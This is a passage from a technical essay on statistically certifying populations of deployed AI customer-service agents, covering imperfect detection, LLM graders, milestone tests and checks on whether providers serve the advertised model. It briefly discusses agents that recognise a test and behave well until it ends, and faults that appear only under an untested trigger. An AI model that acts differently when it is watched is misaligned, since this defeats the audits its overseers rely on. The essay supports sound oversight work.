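With an imperfect test, a draw shows a failure only if the auditor picks a failing instance and the inspection then exposes it. In a population exactly at the required rate, the first has probability 1 − p0 and the second has probability s, so a draw shows a failure with probability (1 − p0) × s. The auditor needs an n for which

(1 − (1 − p0) × s)^n ≤ 1 − C

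which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − (1 − p0) × s)

When s is 0.5, as in the spouse story, a draw from a population with 95% compliance shows a failure with probability 0.025. The formula then gives 118.3, so a 95/95 certificate requires 119 instances instead of 59.

| Detection probability (s) | Clean inspections for 95/95 | Compliance that 59 clean inspections certify at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
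| 1 | 59 | 95.0% |
| 0.9 | 66 | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 119 | 90.1% |
| 0.2 | 299 | 75.2% |
| 0.1 | 598 | 50.5% |

Suppose an auditor certifies a population after 59 clean inspections, assuming that each inspection detects any failure present. If inspections detect only half of failures, a population with 95% compliance will be certified 22% of the time, instead of 5%. If they detect fewer than about 5% of failures, 59 clean inspections are compatible with a population in which every instance fails.

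The detection probability, s, depends on both the test and the kind of failure. If some agents leak only when a caller writes in Welsh, and the auditor tests only in English, s is zero for those agents and no sample, however large, will reveal their failures. The same is true of an agent that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. Since s is an average over all the failing instances in the population, and the auditor doesn't know which kinds of failure are present, it is safest to use the value for the kind that is hardest to detect.

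The operator can measure s by planting failures. Suppose it mixes 20 agents with known faults in with the others, without telling the inspectors which they are. If the inspectors find all 20, s is at least 86% at 95% confidence, and 69 clean inspections of real agents are enough for a 95/95 certificate. The two 5% risks do not add up to 10%, because the auditor certifies only if both results are perfect. A test with s below 86% would probably miss a planted fault, and with a better test, 69 inspections would probably find a failure if compliance were below 95%. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

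A better test can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Kaur compares methods of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single unsuccessful attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the tester instead used a fixed list of prompts that provoked harm 0.1% of the time from the unsafe model and 0.05% from the acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much. If a method succeeds 90% of the time against both models, an unsuccessful attempt provides no evidence about which one is being tested. These rates are illustrative.

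### Surveys of disease-free herds

Vets faced the same problem earlier, because countries that export livestock often have to show that their animals are free of a disease. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) says that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Its formula allows for an imperfect test and a finite population.

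*FFD*, Kopacka's guide to survey software from the Austrian food safety agency, gives the formula for the probability that a whole sample tests negative. If d of N animals are infected and the vet tests n of them, the sample may contain any possible number y of infected animals. The hypergeometric formula gives the probability of each y, and a test with sensitivity s misses all y infected animals with probability (1 − s)^y. Multiplying these two probabilities and adding up the results for every possible y gives the probability that the whole sample tests negative.

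When the population is large, this reduces to the formula for the 119 instances. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant 2012) lists the same formula, but in place of the auditor's 1 − p0 it has a "design prevalence", the infection rate that the survey must be able to detect. The word "freedom" is therefore misleading. According to the documentation of epiR, another package for such surveys, a more correct label would refer to a prevalence below the design value, and only a perfect test of every animal can demonstrate true freedom.

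If the test is imperfect, even inspecting every instance in a small population may not be enough to certify it. With 20 instances, "at least 95% comply" is false if two fail. If the test detects a failing instance with probability s = 0.5, an auditor who inspects all 20 once will miss both failures a quarter of the time, so certifying the claim with 95% confidence requires repeated or better inspections.

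### Instances that err occasionally

If any error makes an instance a failure, then an agent that leaks once in a million conversations is a failure, and no feasible test would find it. A more practical standard counts an instance as a failure only if it errs in at least 1% of its interactions. The auditor then samples at two levels, first choosing instances and then testing each one in multiple interactions.

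If errors occur independently, an instance that errs in 1% of interactions has a 0.99^50, or 60.5%, chance of completing 50 interactions without an error. Testing it on 50 interactions therefore reveals an error with probability s = 39.5%. At that value of s, the auditor needs 151 instances for a 95/95 certificate, or 7,550 interactions in all. With one interaction per instance, s falls to 1%, so the auditor needs more instances (5,990) but fewer interactions (also 5,990).

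The single-interaction design works because it bounds the average error rate at 0.05%. If more than 5% of instances each erred at least 1% of the time, the average would be higher.

Running more interactions per instance lets the auditor test fewer instances but takes more interactions in total, because the auditor learns nothing new from a second error in the same instance. The cheaper design depends on the cost of gaining access to an instance and setting up a test. The table assumes that each interaction costs £0.50 to run and grade.

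| Interactions per instance | Instances | Total interactions | Cost if setup is free | Cost if setup is £20 per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,990 | 5,990 | £2,995 | £122,795 |
| 10 | 626 | 6,260 | £3,130 | £15,650 |
| 50 | 151 | 7,550 | £3,775 | £6,795 |
| 100 | 94 | 9,400 | £4,700 | £6,580 |
| 200 | 68 | 13,600 | £6,800 | £8,160 |

An auditor who can reach every instance through one automated interface should spread the interactions across many instances. If someone has to copy each agent's memory and permissions into a safe test environment, running 50 to 100 interactions per instance takes much less effort. The 50-interaction design takes less total effort than the single-interaction design once setting up an instance takes more than about a quarter of the effort of one interaction.

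Vets make the same calculation with herds as instances and animals as interactions. Infection clusters within herds, so a few herds may have many infected animals while most have none. Kopacka uses simulated data for 15,287 sheep herds, with a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds, a test that detects 90% of infected animals, and 20% of the animals infected in any infected herd. At a cost of 30 per herd and 7 per animal, the cheapest plan with a fixed number of animals per herd tests five animals in each of 1,830 herds. Testing five animals detects an infected herd 77% of the time on average because a fifth of its animals are infected, but an agent that errs in only 1% of interactions would be much harder to detect with five tests.

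The zero-failure rule refuses certification after a single error, even though this standard tolerates some errors. Suppose every agent errs in 0.1% of interactions, a tenth of the limit, so that all 100,000 comply. The chance of seeing no error in 7,550 interactions is about one in 2,000, so the auditor will almost certainly refuse a fully compliant population. The auditor could instead count an instance as a failure only after two errors in its 50 interactions. That reduces s to 8.9% and raises the sample to 669 instances and 33,450 interactions, but the same population now passes 45% of the time. An auditor who adopts a percentage standard should probably plan for the larger sample, or expect to certify only agents that almost never err.

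### Automated graders

An auditor with thousands of interactions to judge will probably use another language model to grade them. Any leaks the grader misses lower s, the probability that inspecting a failing agent detects the failure. If inspections provoke a leak from half of the failing agents and the grader recognises 80% of the leaks, s is 0.4 and a 95/95 certificate requires a sample of 149 instances.

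False alarms have the opposite effect. They cause the auditor to refuse good populations and never help a bad one pass. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of compliant agents, a perfect population gets through 59 inspections without a flag only 55% of the time. If it wrongly flags 5%, that falls to about 5% of the time.

The usual remedy is to have a person check every flag. Kopacka assumes no false positives because vets re-test any animal that tests positive. But USDA APHIS, the American animal health agency, warns that a testing protocol designed to eliminate false positives also detects fewer real cases, so the sample size must reflect the sensitivity of the whole protocol. If the grader catches 90% of failures and the human reviewer confirms 90% of those, s is 0.81 and the auditor needs 73 inspections, compared with 66 for the grader alone. Alternatively, the auditor can accept a few flags.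 *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a version of Cameron and Baldock's method that allows positive results up to a set maximum instead of requiring zero.

If the auditor wants an estimate of the failure rate rather than a certificate, there is a standard correction for grader error:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)

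Sergeant gives this correction for disease prevalence, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 95% of answers are right, it accepts only 87% of answers. If few are right, it accepts more answers than are right. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's two error rates from answers that people have also graded, and widen the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with 200 answers graded by people, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did.

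Human graders could instead judge a random sample directly. Lee and colleagues compared this with using a judge model, for the same human effort, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. None of the seven judge models they tested was accurate enough to beat direct human grading, although one was on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that when 95% of outputs are good, a judge is worth using only if it is right about 96% of the time on both good and bad outputs. When 99% are good, it has to be right about 99% of the time on both.

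Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a certificate. To show that the failure rate is below a limit α, they convert α into the share of outputs that the judge would flag at that limit:

false alarm rate + (share of failures caught − false alarm rate) × α

They then lower this threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose people grade 100 outputs and find five failures. The judge catches four of them and also flags two of the 95 good outputs. For a limit of 5%, the allowance lowers the threshold from 6.0% to 3.2%. Even if the judge then grades 10,000 more outputs, the model passes only if its true failure rate is about 1.5% or less. Most of the gap between 1.5% and 5% comes from the small human sample, so the auditor would gain more from another hundred human grades than from another 10,000 automated ones.

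Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the human-labeled sample is extremely small, as is usual in a zero-failure audit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the uncertainty by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which introduces a small bias. It reports the largest gains when human labels are scarce.

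In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and then, if still uncertain, refers the case to a person. The method limits the share of the judge's own verdicts that are wrong, but this does not guarantee a high s. If 5% of agents fail, a judge that passes every agent is wrong only 5% of the time but catches none of the failures.

### Tasks with several steps

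Some failures take several steps. To take over an account, an attacker might have to get an agent to reveal a customer's email address, change it, reset the password and turn off the security alerts. To test whether a model could carry out a dangerous task of this kind, developers often divide it into milestones and run the model a few times from a prepared state at each one. Even if the model never succeeds, these tests cover only a few attempts at each milestone, while the risk in deployment comes from many attempts at the whole task.

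Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that what such a record certifies depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. They reanalyse a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. They ask how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

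A model that succeeded 8.8% of the time at each milestone would still fail all 40 runs with probability 2.5%, so 40 failed runs do not show that the success rates are zero. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it must pass all four milestones in a row, which at that rate has probability 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. In B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone, such a streak can begin at no more than B − 3 points, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

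If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and they need not be consecutive. With the same success rate, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and exceeds 1% in 11. The same clean sample therefore covers 169 attempts if failures reset progress, but only 10 if they don't. If a developer wrongly assumed that failures reset progress, a model with this success rate would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

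The gap widens for stricter claims. To show that a four-milestone task has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being completed within a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean runs if failures reset progress and about 16 million if they do not. The operator of the customer-service agents could make certification much easier by ending the session and clearing the agent's memory after each refused request, as long as the attacker cannot use what an earlier session revealed.

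These figures also assume that a model is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared state, whatever happened before. The tests do not check this assumption, which would be false if the model learned from its failed attempts or if one hidden weakness made every milestone easy at once. The calculation also leaves out shortcuts that skip a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates understated how often models completed whole tasks, so a developer should also run the whole task from the beginning where that is safe.

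## Designing an audit of a deployed population

Before inspecting any of the 100,000 customer-service agents, the auditor has to decide what counts as a failure, which agents the certificate will cover, how strong a claim to make and how to draw the sample. If any of these decisions is left until the results are in, the operator or the auditor could make it in a way that favors the outcome they want.

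### The standard, the list and the required rate

The standard must describe something an inspector can observe. For example, the American rules on children's sleepwear were written to prevent burns, but inspectors measure the length of the char that a specified flame leaves on a garment, and an average above 17.8 cm is unacceptable. *Considerations in the Use of Sampling Plans for Effecting Compliance* (Broussalian, Farrar and colleagues, 1975), a study for the US National Bureau of Standards, compares a standard to the law and a sampling procedure to the rules of evidence with an automatic judge and jury. It warns against defining a good batch as one that passes the sampling procedure, because bad batches sometimes pass and good ones sometimes fail.

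The auditor could specify that an agent instance fails if, in any of 40 scripted situations, it gives customer data to a caller who has not passed the identity check.

The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws, and the certificate covers only the instances on it. The auditor asks for a register of all instances running at one moment, say noon on 7 September 2026, and compares it with records that the operator keeps for other reasons, such as bills for computing time or the list of active access credentials. Suppose the register has 96,000 entries but the credentials indicate 100,000 instances. If nobody can identify the other 4,000, the auditor can either certify only the 96,000 or count the missing ones as failures. A 95% requirement allows 5,000 failures among 100,000 instances, so counting the missing 4,000 as failures leaves 1,000 for the 96,000 on the list. This raises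 the required compliance rate on the list to almost 99% and the sample size from 59 to 287. It is usually easier for the operator to find the missing instances and add them to the register.

Short-lived instances are easier to overlook. Suppose that at any moment 99,000 agents are permanent and 1,000 exist for a single five-minute conversation. The short-lived ones make up 1% of the register at noon, but 288,000 of them run each day, making up 74% of that day's instances. If all of them, and only they, leaked, compliance would be 99% at noon and 26% over the day. The auditor can either limit the certificate to instances running at the stated time or sample from a log of every instance started during a period. Sampling from the log works only if the operator saves enough of each instance's configuration and memory to recreate it.

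The auditor and the operator then fix the required compliance rate and the confidence level. An auditor who finds one failure among 59 instances could truthfully certify that at least 92% comply, at 95% confidence. But if the customers had asked for 95%, the audit should end in a refusal, and a certificate for 92% would hide that. In this example the parties agree to require 95% compliance at 95% confidence, with no failures allowed in the sample. The inspectors find all 20 planted faults in a trial run, but they could still miss some in the audit, so the auditor plans 69 inspections instead of 59.

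### A draw that nobody can predict or steer

An operator who knows which agents the auditor will inspect can repair only those. An auditor who chooses freely might favour agents that are convenient to inspect. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) addresses both problems for household meters in its guide *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017). Every meter in the batch must have the same probability of selection, and only the official verification body, or someone under its direct supervision, may select and inspect the sample. Nobody may repair or adjust a selected meter before its inspection.

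With software, the parties can also make the draw checkable. The auditor chooses a secret number and publishes its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that commits the auditor to the number without revealing it. The operator then hands over the final register, and the auditor publishes a fingerprint of that too. The auditor combines that evening's national lottery result with the secret number to get the starting value for a published random-number program, which picks 69 lines of the register. The operator cannot predict the draw without the secret number, and the auditor cannot steer it without rigging the lottery. After the audit, the auditor reveals the number so that anyone with the register can repeat the draw.

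The operator should learn which instance comes next only when its inspection begins. The register should also be final before the draw, because an operator who could edit it afterward could put different agents on the chosen lines.

### Refusals and failed inspections

The auditor should count a sampled instance as a failure if its inspection can't be completed. The operator may say that a client's contract forbids access, or the instance may crash, time out or disappear between the draw and the inspection.

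Replacing an unavailable instance with another random one can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose exactly 95% of the agents comply, the operator knows which ones leak, and it may replace up to three of the 59 sampled instances with random ones. The operator then passes the audit 60% of the time instead of 5%. If only one replacement is allowed, it passes 19% of the time.

OIML allows at most 6% of the sample to be replaced because of outside damage, a broken seal or a missing meter. According to the guide, if more of the sample has these defects, too many meters in the whole batch probably have them. Inaccessible meters do not count towards the 6%, but the spares are limited, and if they run out the owner's application fails. Allowing replacements is a reasonable compromise when the owner seldom knows which meters read wrongly. An operator with full logs of its agents' conversations may know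 which ones leak, and could use replacements to remove them from the sample.

If the auditor's own equipment breaks down before the test starts, the auditor repeats the test on the same instance and records the reason.

Under the strict rule, a fully compliant population can fail the audit. If every agent complies but 1% are unreachable, all 69 inspections will succeed only half the time. An operator who expects unreachable agents should fix the problem before the audit or agree in advance on a larger sample that allows a few failures.

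### The certificate

All 69 inspections take place and none finds a leak. The auditor can then write:

> The operator's register listed 100,000 instances of the customer-service agent at noon UTC on 7 September 2026. The auditor checked the register against the operator's active access credentials, drew 69 instances from it at random, and inspected all of them on 8 and 9 September against the standard in Annex A. None failed, and the operator refused no inspection. The auditor certifies, at 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the listed instances met the standard, so as many as 5,000 may fail it. An auditor using this procedure would certify a population with less than 95% compliance at most 5% of the time. The certificate does not cover instances missing from the register or started after noon on 7 September. The auditor assumes that an inspection exposes at least 86% of failing instances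 (inspectors found 20 of 20 planted faults) and that the agents treat real callers as they treated the inspectors. This was the first audit of this population. The certificate expires on 7 October 2026, or earlier if the operator changes the model, the instructions or the permissions.

The sentence about 5,000 failing instances follows directly from the 95%, and a customer is more likely to understand it, though few operators will like publishing it.

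### Sampling by group

The operator may serve several client companies, each with its own configuration template, and the auditor may want to sample from all of them, which is called stratification. If the auditor samples each group in proportion to its size, the overall claim is at least as strong as with a plain random sample.

Suppose the groups make up shares w₁, w₂, … of the population and have compliance rates p₁, p₂, …. From a total sample of n, the auditor takes n × w₁ instances from the first group, n × w₂ from the second, and so on. The chance that all of them are clean is

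p₁^(n × w₁) × p₂^(n × w₂) × … = (p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …)^n

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' rates, and the overall compliance rate p is their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the chance of a sample with no failures is at most p^n, the chance for a plain random sample. If a group's share of the sample is not a whole number, the auditor rounds it up.

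Sampling each group in proportion to its size helps most when one group contains all the failures. If a client with 5,000 agents has a template that makes every one of them leak, a simple random sample of 59 misses that client about 5% of the time. A proportional sample takes three agents from that client, so it always finds the leak. If all the groups have the same compliance rate, the two methods perform equally well.

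Taking equal numbers from unequal groups is risky because the sample can miss failures concentrated in a large group. Suppose one client has 91,000 agents and nine others have 1,000 each. Inspecting six agents per client gives a sample of 60, but if all 5,000 failing agents belong to the large client, the audit will find none of them 71% of the time.

A proportional sample supports a claim only about the whole population. If ten clients have 10,000 agents each and every client wants 95/95 for its own group, the number of inspections depends on how the auditor issues the certificates.

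If one certificate covers all ten groups, and the auditor refuses it after any failure, 59 inspections per group are enough. The certificate is false only if at least one group is below 95% compliance, and that group's own 59 inspections would all be clean at most 5% of the time. Inspecting the other nine groups can only make a refusal more likely. If all 590 inspections are clean, they also support a claim of at least 99.49% compliance for the whole population with 95% confidence, and the auditor can put both claims on the certificate.

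If the auditor certifies ten groups separately, with 59 inspections per group, and every group's compliance rate is just below 95%, the chance of issuing at least one false certificate is 39%. To keep that chance within 5%, the auditor limits each group's chance of a false certificate to 0.5%, which requires ln(0.005) / ln(0.95) = 103.3, or 104 inspections per group.

| True compliance in every group | Chance of the joint certificate (590 inspections) | Chance of a certificate for each group (1,040 inspections) |
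|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 55% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 94% | 99% |

The joint certificate requires 450 fewer inspections than separate certificates, but finding one leaking agent at any client means that none of the ten clients is certified. Separate certificates are probably worth the extra inspections unless the operator has good reason to expect near-perfect compliance at every client.

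### Pyjamas and electricity meters

Regulators have sampled products for compliance for decades. Broussalian and colleagues wrote when the US Consumer Product Safety Commission was reconsidering whether to include sampling plans in mandatory safety standards, as the rules for mattresses and children's sleepwear already did. They describe five ways a regulator can gain compliance: follow up complaints, test products bought from shops, rely on the manufacturer's voluntary checks, require the manufacturer to sample at the factory, or test a prototype before production.

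In their view, complaints and shop purchases are good at exposing fraud and incompetence but poor at detecting marginal or intermittent faults. Prototype testing catches hazards in the design but does not suit products whose safety depends on control of the production process. Testing an AI model before release is a form of prototype testing. An operator who then gives each of 100,000 agents its own instructions and permissions is running a production process, and testing the model alone cannot show how well that process works.

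The AQL plans used in military purchasing assume regular deliveries from one supplier, so they did not fit this task. Broussalian and colleagues concluded that regulators would have to design their procedures case by case until someone demonstrated general schemes for compliance testing. They also noted that a manufacturer who followed a prescribed sampling plan might still face civil liability for a defective item that got through.

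Utility meters are a closer parallel to deployed agents, because they are already in people's homes. A meter's official verification expires after some years, and replacing every meter then is expensive. Under OIML's guide, the owner can ask for a sampling inspection instead. If the batch passes, all its meters can stay in use for an extra period, typically half the original one. If it fails, the owner must take them all out of service before the verification expires.

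The example plans in the guide are for a limiting failure rate of 8% and a consumer's risk of 10%, or roughly 92/90.

| Meters in the batch | Inspections | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,200 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,201 to 3,200 | 80 | 3 |
| 3,201 to 10,000 | 125 | 5 |
| 10,001 to 35,000 | 200 | 10 |

The sample grows with the batch mainly to protect the owner, who has more to lose when a large batch fails. A batch in which 3% of meters are faulty passes the first plan about 56% of the time and the last one 96% of the time. The guide lets the owner of a small batch choose a larger plan for this reason, but nobody may switch plans once sampling has begun unless the national regulator agrees. For small batches of heat meters it uses zero-failure plans of 24 to 32 inspections. (The formula for a large population gives 28.)

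All meters in a batch must be of the same model and accuracy class, and must have been made or last verified within a year of each other. Water meters must also have carried similar water. These rules stop an owner from hiding a few bad meters in a large batch of good ones, though the arithmetic works without them. An auditor of AI agents could likewise refuse to cover different models or permission levels with one certificate.

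Other authorities have similar schemes. GSO's *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2021) adopts the OIML guide as a Gulf standard, and the British *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook 3.7* describes a national programme for household gas and electricity meters. Vehicle regulators also test the exhaust of cars already on the road. Some carmakers defeated this check with software that recognised the test.

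### AI law has no required rate

The meter guide calls the choice of plan "a purely political decision on the level of consumer protection". Politicians do not seem to have made that decision for AI systems. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reviewed the main frameworks in the European Union, China and the United States, along with the Council of Europe's AI convention, and found none that defines acceptable risk as a number or gives a technical method for checking it. Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, require risk management, accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems, but do not specify the form of evidence required. Those duties have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review. Levy and Perl did not examine every national or state law, so a narrower rule with a rate and a confidence level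 may exist. Without one, the operator, its customers and the auditor must themselves agree on 95/95 or something stricter.

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

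RoMA starts with one input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many small random changes to the photograph and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a change would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

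A zero-failure audit samples the deployed population, whereas Levy and Perl sample inputs to one model, so their certificate would not cover 100,000 agents with different permissions. Their method can estimate the rate of errors that never occurred in the test by extending a normal curve beyond the observed scores, but they acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normal. The zero-failure rule makes no assumption about how scores are distributed. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within one percentage point of exact calculations on small aviation networks. Agreement that close is encouraging for a required rate of 95%, but it is little help with their main example, an emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours.

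Hoeffding's inequality also requires large samples. A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 600 inputs, about ten times as many as the zero-failure rule needs to bound the failure rate at 5%. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 billion billion inputs, compared with 4.6 billion tests without a failure under the zero-failure rule. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and say full validation would need a real deployed system. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the risk for an agent that strangers try to talk into disclosing data.

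The first stage of the proposal is more convincing than the second. An authority could publish a required compliance rate and a confidence level for a class of AI systems and let the auditor use any valid sampling method.

### Is the operator running the advertised model?

Audits that check which model a provider is serving are the closest thing to routine sampling of deployed AI systems. Many operators rent a model through an endpoint, an internet address where their software sends text and receives replies. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed copy that uses less precise numbers.

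In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected replies from an endpoint and from the original model, usually ten for each of 20 to 25 prompts, and compared the texts position by position. If replies resemble others from the same source more than those from the other, the two sources probably differ. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies, and 11 differed from the published model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

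A pass in this kind of test is weaker evidence than it seems. Gao and colleagues assume that the provider is honest until the data show otherwise, whereas a zero-failure audit requires evidence of compliance. Their error limit therefore caps the chance of accusing an honest provider, but not the chance of passing a dishonest one. In their simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time.

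An auditor could still use the test to inspect endpoints in a zero-failure audit. With a detection probability of 0.77, a 95/95 certificate requires a sample of 76 endpoints. The auditor would also need to recheck every flagged endpoint with a second, more reliable test, because otherwise false alarms alone would make almost any compliant population fail.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which sends specially chosen questions and matches the replies to a database of known models. The researchers did not contact the resellers during the audit, because resellers who were warned might have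 changed what they served.

They also tried the tests on endpoints whose true model they knew. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions, and Gao and colleagues' test missed 19%. Even a correct match did not guarantee the expected performance. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model scored about 37% on a medical exam there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. An auditor who cares about correct answers therefore needs a standard for the answers as well as for the model's identity.

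A provider can also use a different model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on text alone lose power as the share of substituted requests falls. Text classifiers did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. Asking a model for its name was no better, since a provider can instruct it to give another one.

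Later tests try to learn more from each request. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the provider. The auditor generates about 100 replies to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model and checks where the provider's reply ranks among them. If the provider is honest, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this test and the one by Gao and colleagues compare overall patterns of text without using the random seed, the starting number that determines a model's random choices. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show to users.

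*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution. Honest providers also change a model's output, such as by adding their own instructions or making its word choices more or less random. These changes tend to affect all replies, whereas occasionally substituting another model makes only a few replies unusual. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to score how surprising each reply is, adjusts for any shift common to the whole batch, and counts the replies that still stand out.

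With 200 requests, the method flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. *API-TAIL* compared it with the two earlier tests in two settings, and those tests, adapted to allow for the same honest variation, never detected the substitution. The method failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

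If an auditor could recognise every substituted reply, 29 requests with no substitutions would be enough to certify that at least 90% of replies came from the right model. *API-TAIL* needs 200 requests and still misses some cases, because an auditor can rarely tell from a single reply which model wrote it. Cai and colleagues suggest running models on secure hardware that can prove which program it is executing, but that requires the provider's cooperation. An auditor of the customer-service agents could require that cooperation as a condition of the certificate.

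## Independence and failures with a shared cause

If one model runs all 100,000 customer-service agents, a fault in that model can affect every agent. Inspecting 59 of these near-identical agents still provides 59 separate pieces of evidence for a certificate that covers only the agents running on the day of the audit. The inspections are not 59 separate pieces of evidence if someone extends the certificate to other days, or to agents that the operator has not deployed yet.

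### Why a random sample tolerates shared faults

In the earlier example, one client's template makes all 5,000 of its agents leak. Although these failures share a cause, a random sample of 59 is no more likely to miss them than if each agent leaked for a different reason. At the time of the audit, each agent either meets the standard or doesn't. Only the auditor's selection of agents is random, and it doesn't depend on their templates.

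Statisticians call this design-based inference, because the probabilities come from the sampling design. In model-based inference, the analyst instead treats the agents' statuses as random outcomes of a process and draws conclusions about that process. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) traces the design-based view of surveys to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

A dispute in geology over Wilks's tolerance limits arose from confusing independent sampling with independence in the population being sampled. Barnes (1988), in *Bounding the required sample size for geologic site characterization*, objected that the limits assume independent data, which is unrealistic underground because neighbouring points tend to be alike. De Gruijter and ter Braak (1990), in *Model-Free Estimation from Spatial Samples*, replied that classical sampling theory does not assume that values in the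 ground are independent. If a surveyor picks locations at random and independently of each other, the measurements are independent too, however smoothly the soil varies. Their follow-up, *Design-based versus model-based sampling strategies* (1992), showed that simple random sampling needed fewer measurements than Barnes's model-based plan.

In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus drew two random points from one simulated field 1,000 times, and the first value did not help to predict the second. When he instead simulated 1,000 fields and measured each at the same two points, 10 metres apart, the two values were correlated. Brus also disagrees both with critics who claim that the classical formula overstates the uncertainty for spatial data and with those who claim that it understates it.

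### When dependent inspections still give the guarantee

Even when the results do depend on one another, the 5% limit on false acceptance can survive. The chance that n inspections are all clean is always

P(1st clean) × P(2nd clean | 1st clean) × … × P(nth clean | first n − 1 clean)

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any events, dependent or not.

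If a population's compliance rate is below the required rate p0, and the next draw fails with probability at least 1 − p0 however many draws have passed without a failure, then each draw's conditional probability of passing is at most p0. The probability that all n draws pass is the product of these conditional probabilities, so it is at most p0^n. For 59 inspections and a required rate of 95%, this bound is 4.8%. Under this assumption, the bound holds even if the draws are not independent.

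The condition does not hold when a clean result makes the next failure less likely. Independent draws meet it, and so do draws without replacement, because each clean draw raises the share of failures among the items not yet drawn.

Salako and Zhao, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of this kind for tests that follow one another. A share x of all tests fail, and a failure follows a failure with probability λ. Write q for the chance that a failure follows a clean test. Because the overall failure rate stays at x, x = λx + q(1 − x), which gives

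q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is smaller than x, q is larger than x and the chain-rule condition holds. If λ is larger than x, failures come in runs, q is smaller than x, and the condition does not hold. An auditor could see such runs if a fault comes and goes while they test conversations one after another. The table shows the effect when 5% of tests fail overall.

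| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance that a failure follows a clean test (q) | Chance that 59 tests are all clean | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 4.1% | 56 |
| 5% (independent) | 5.0% | 4.8% | 59 |
| 20% | 4.2% | 7.8% | 70 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 20% | 112 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 70% | 559 |
| 100% | 0 | 95% | No number is enough |

If failures tend to cluster slightly, the auditor needs only a few extra tests. But the guarantee no longer holds when one clean test makes it almost certain that the next will be clean.

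### A fault that is active one day in twenty

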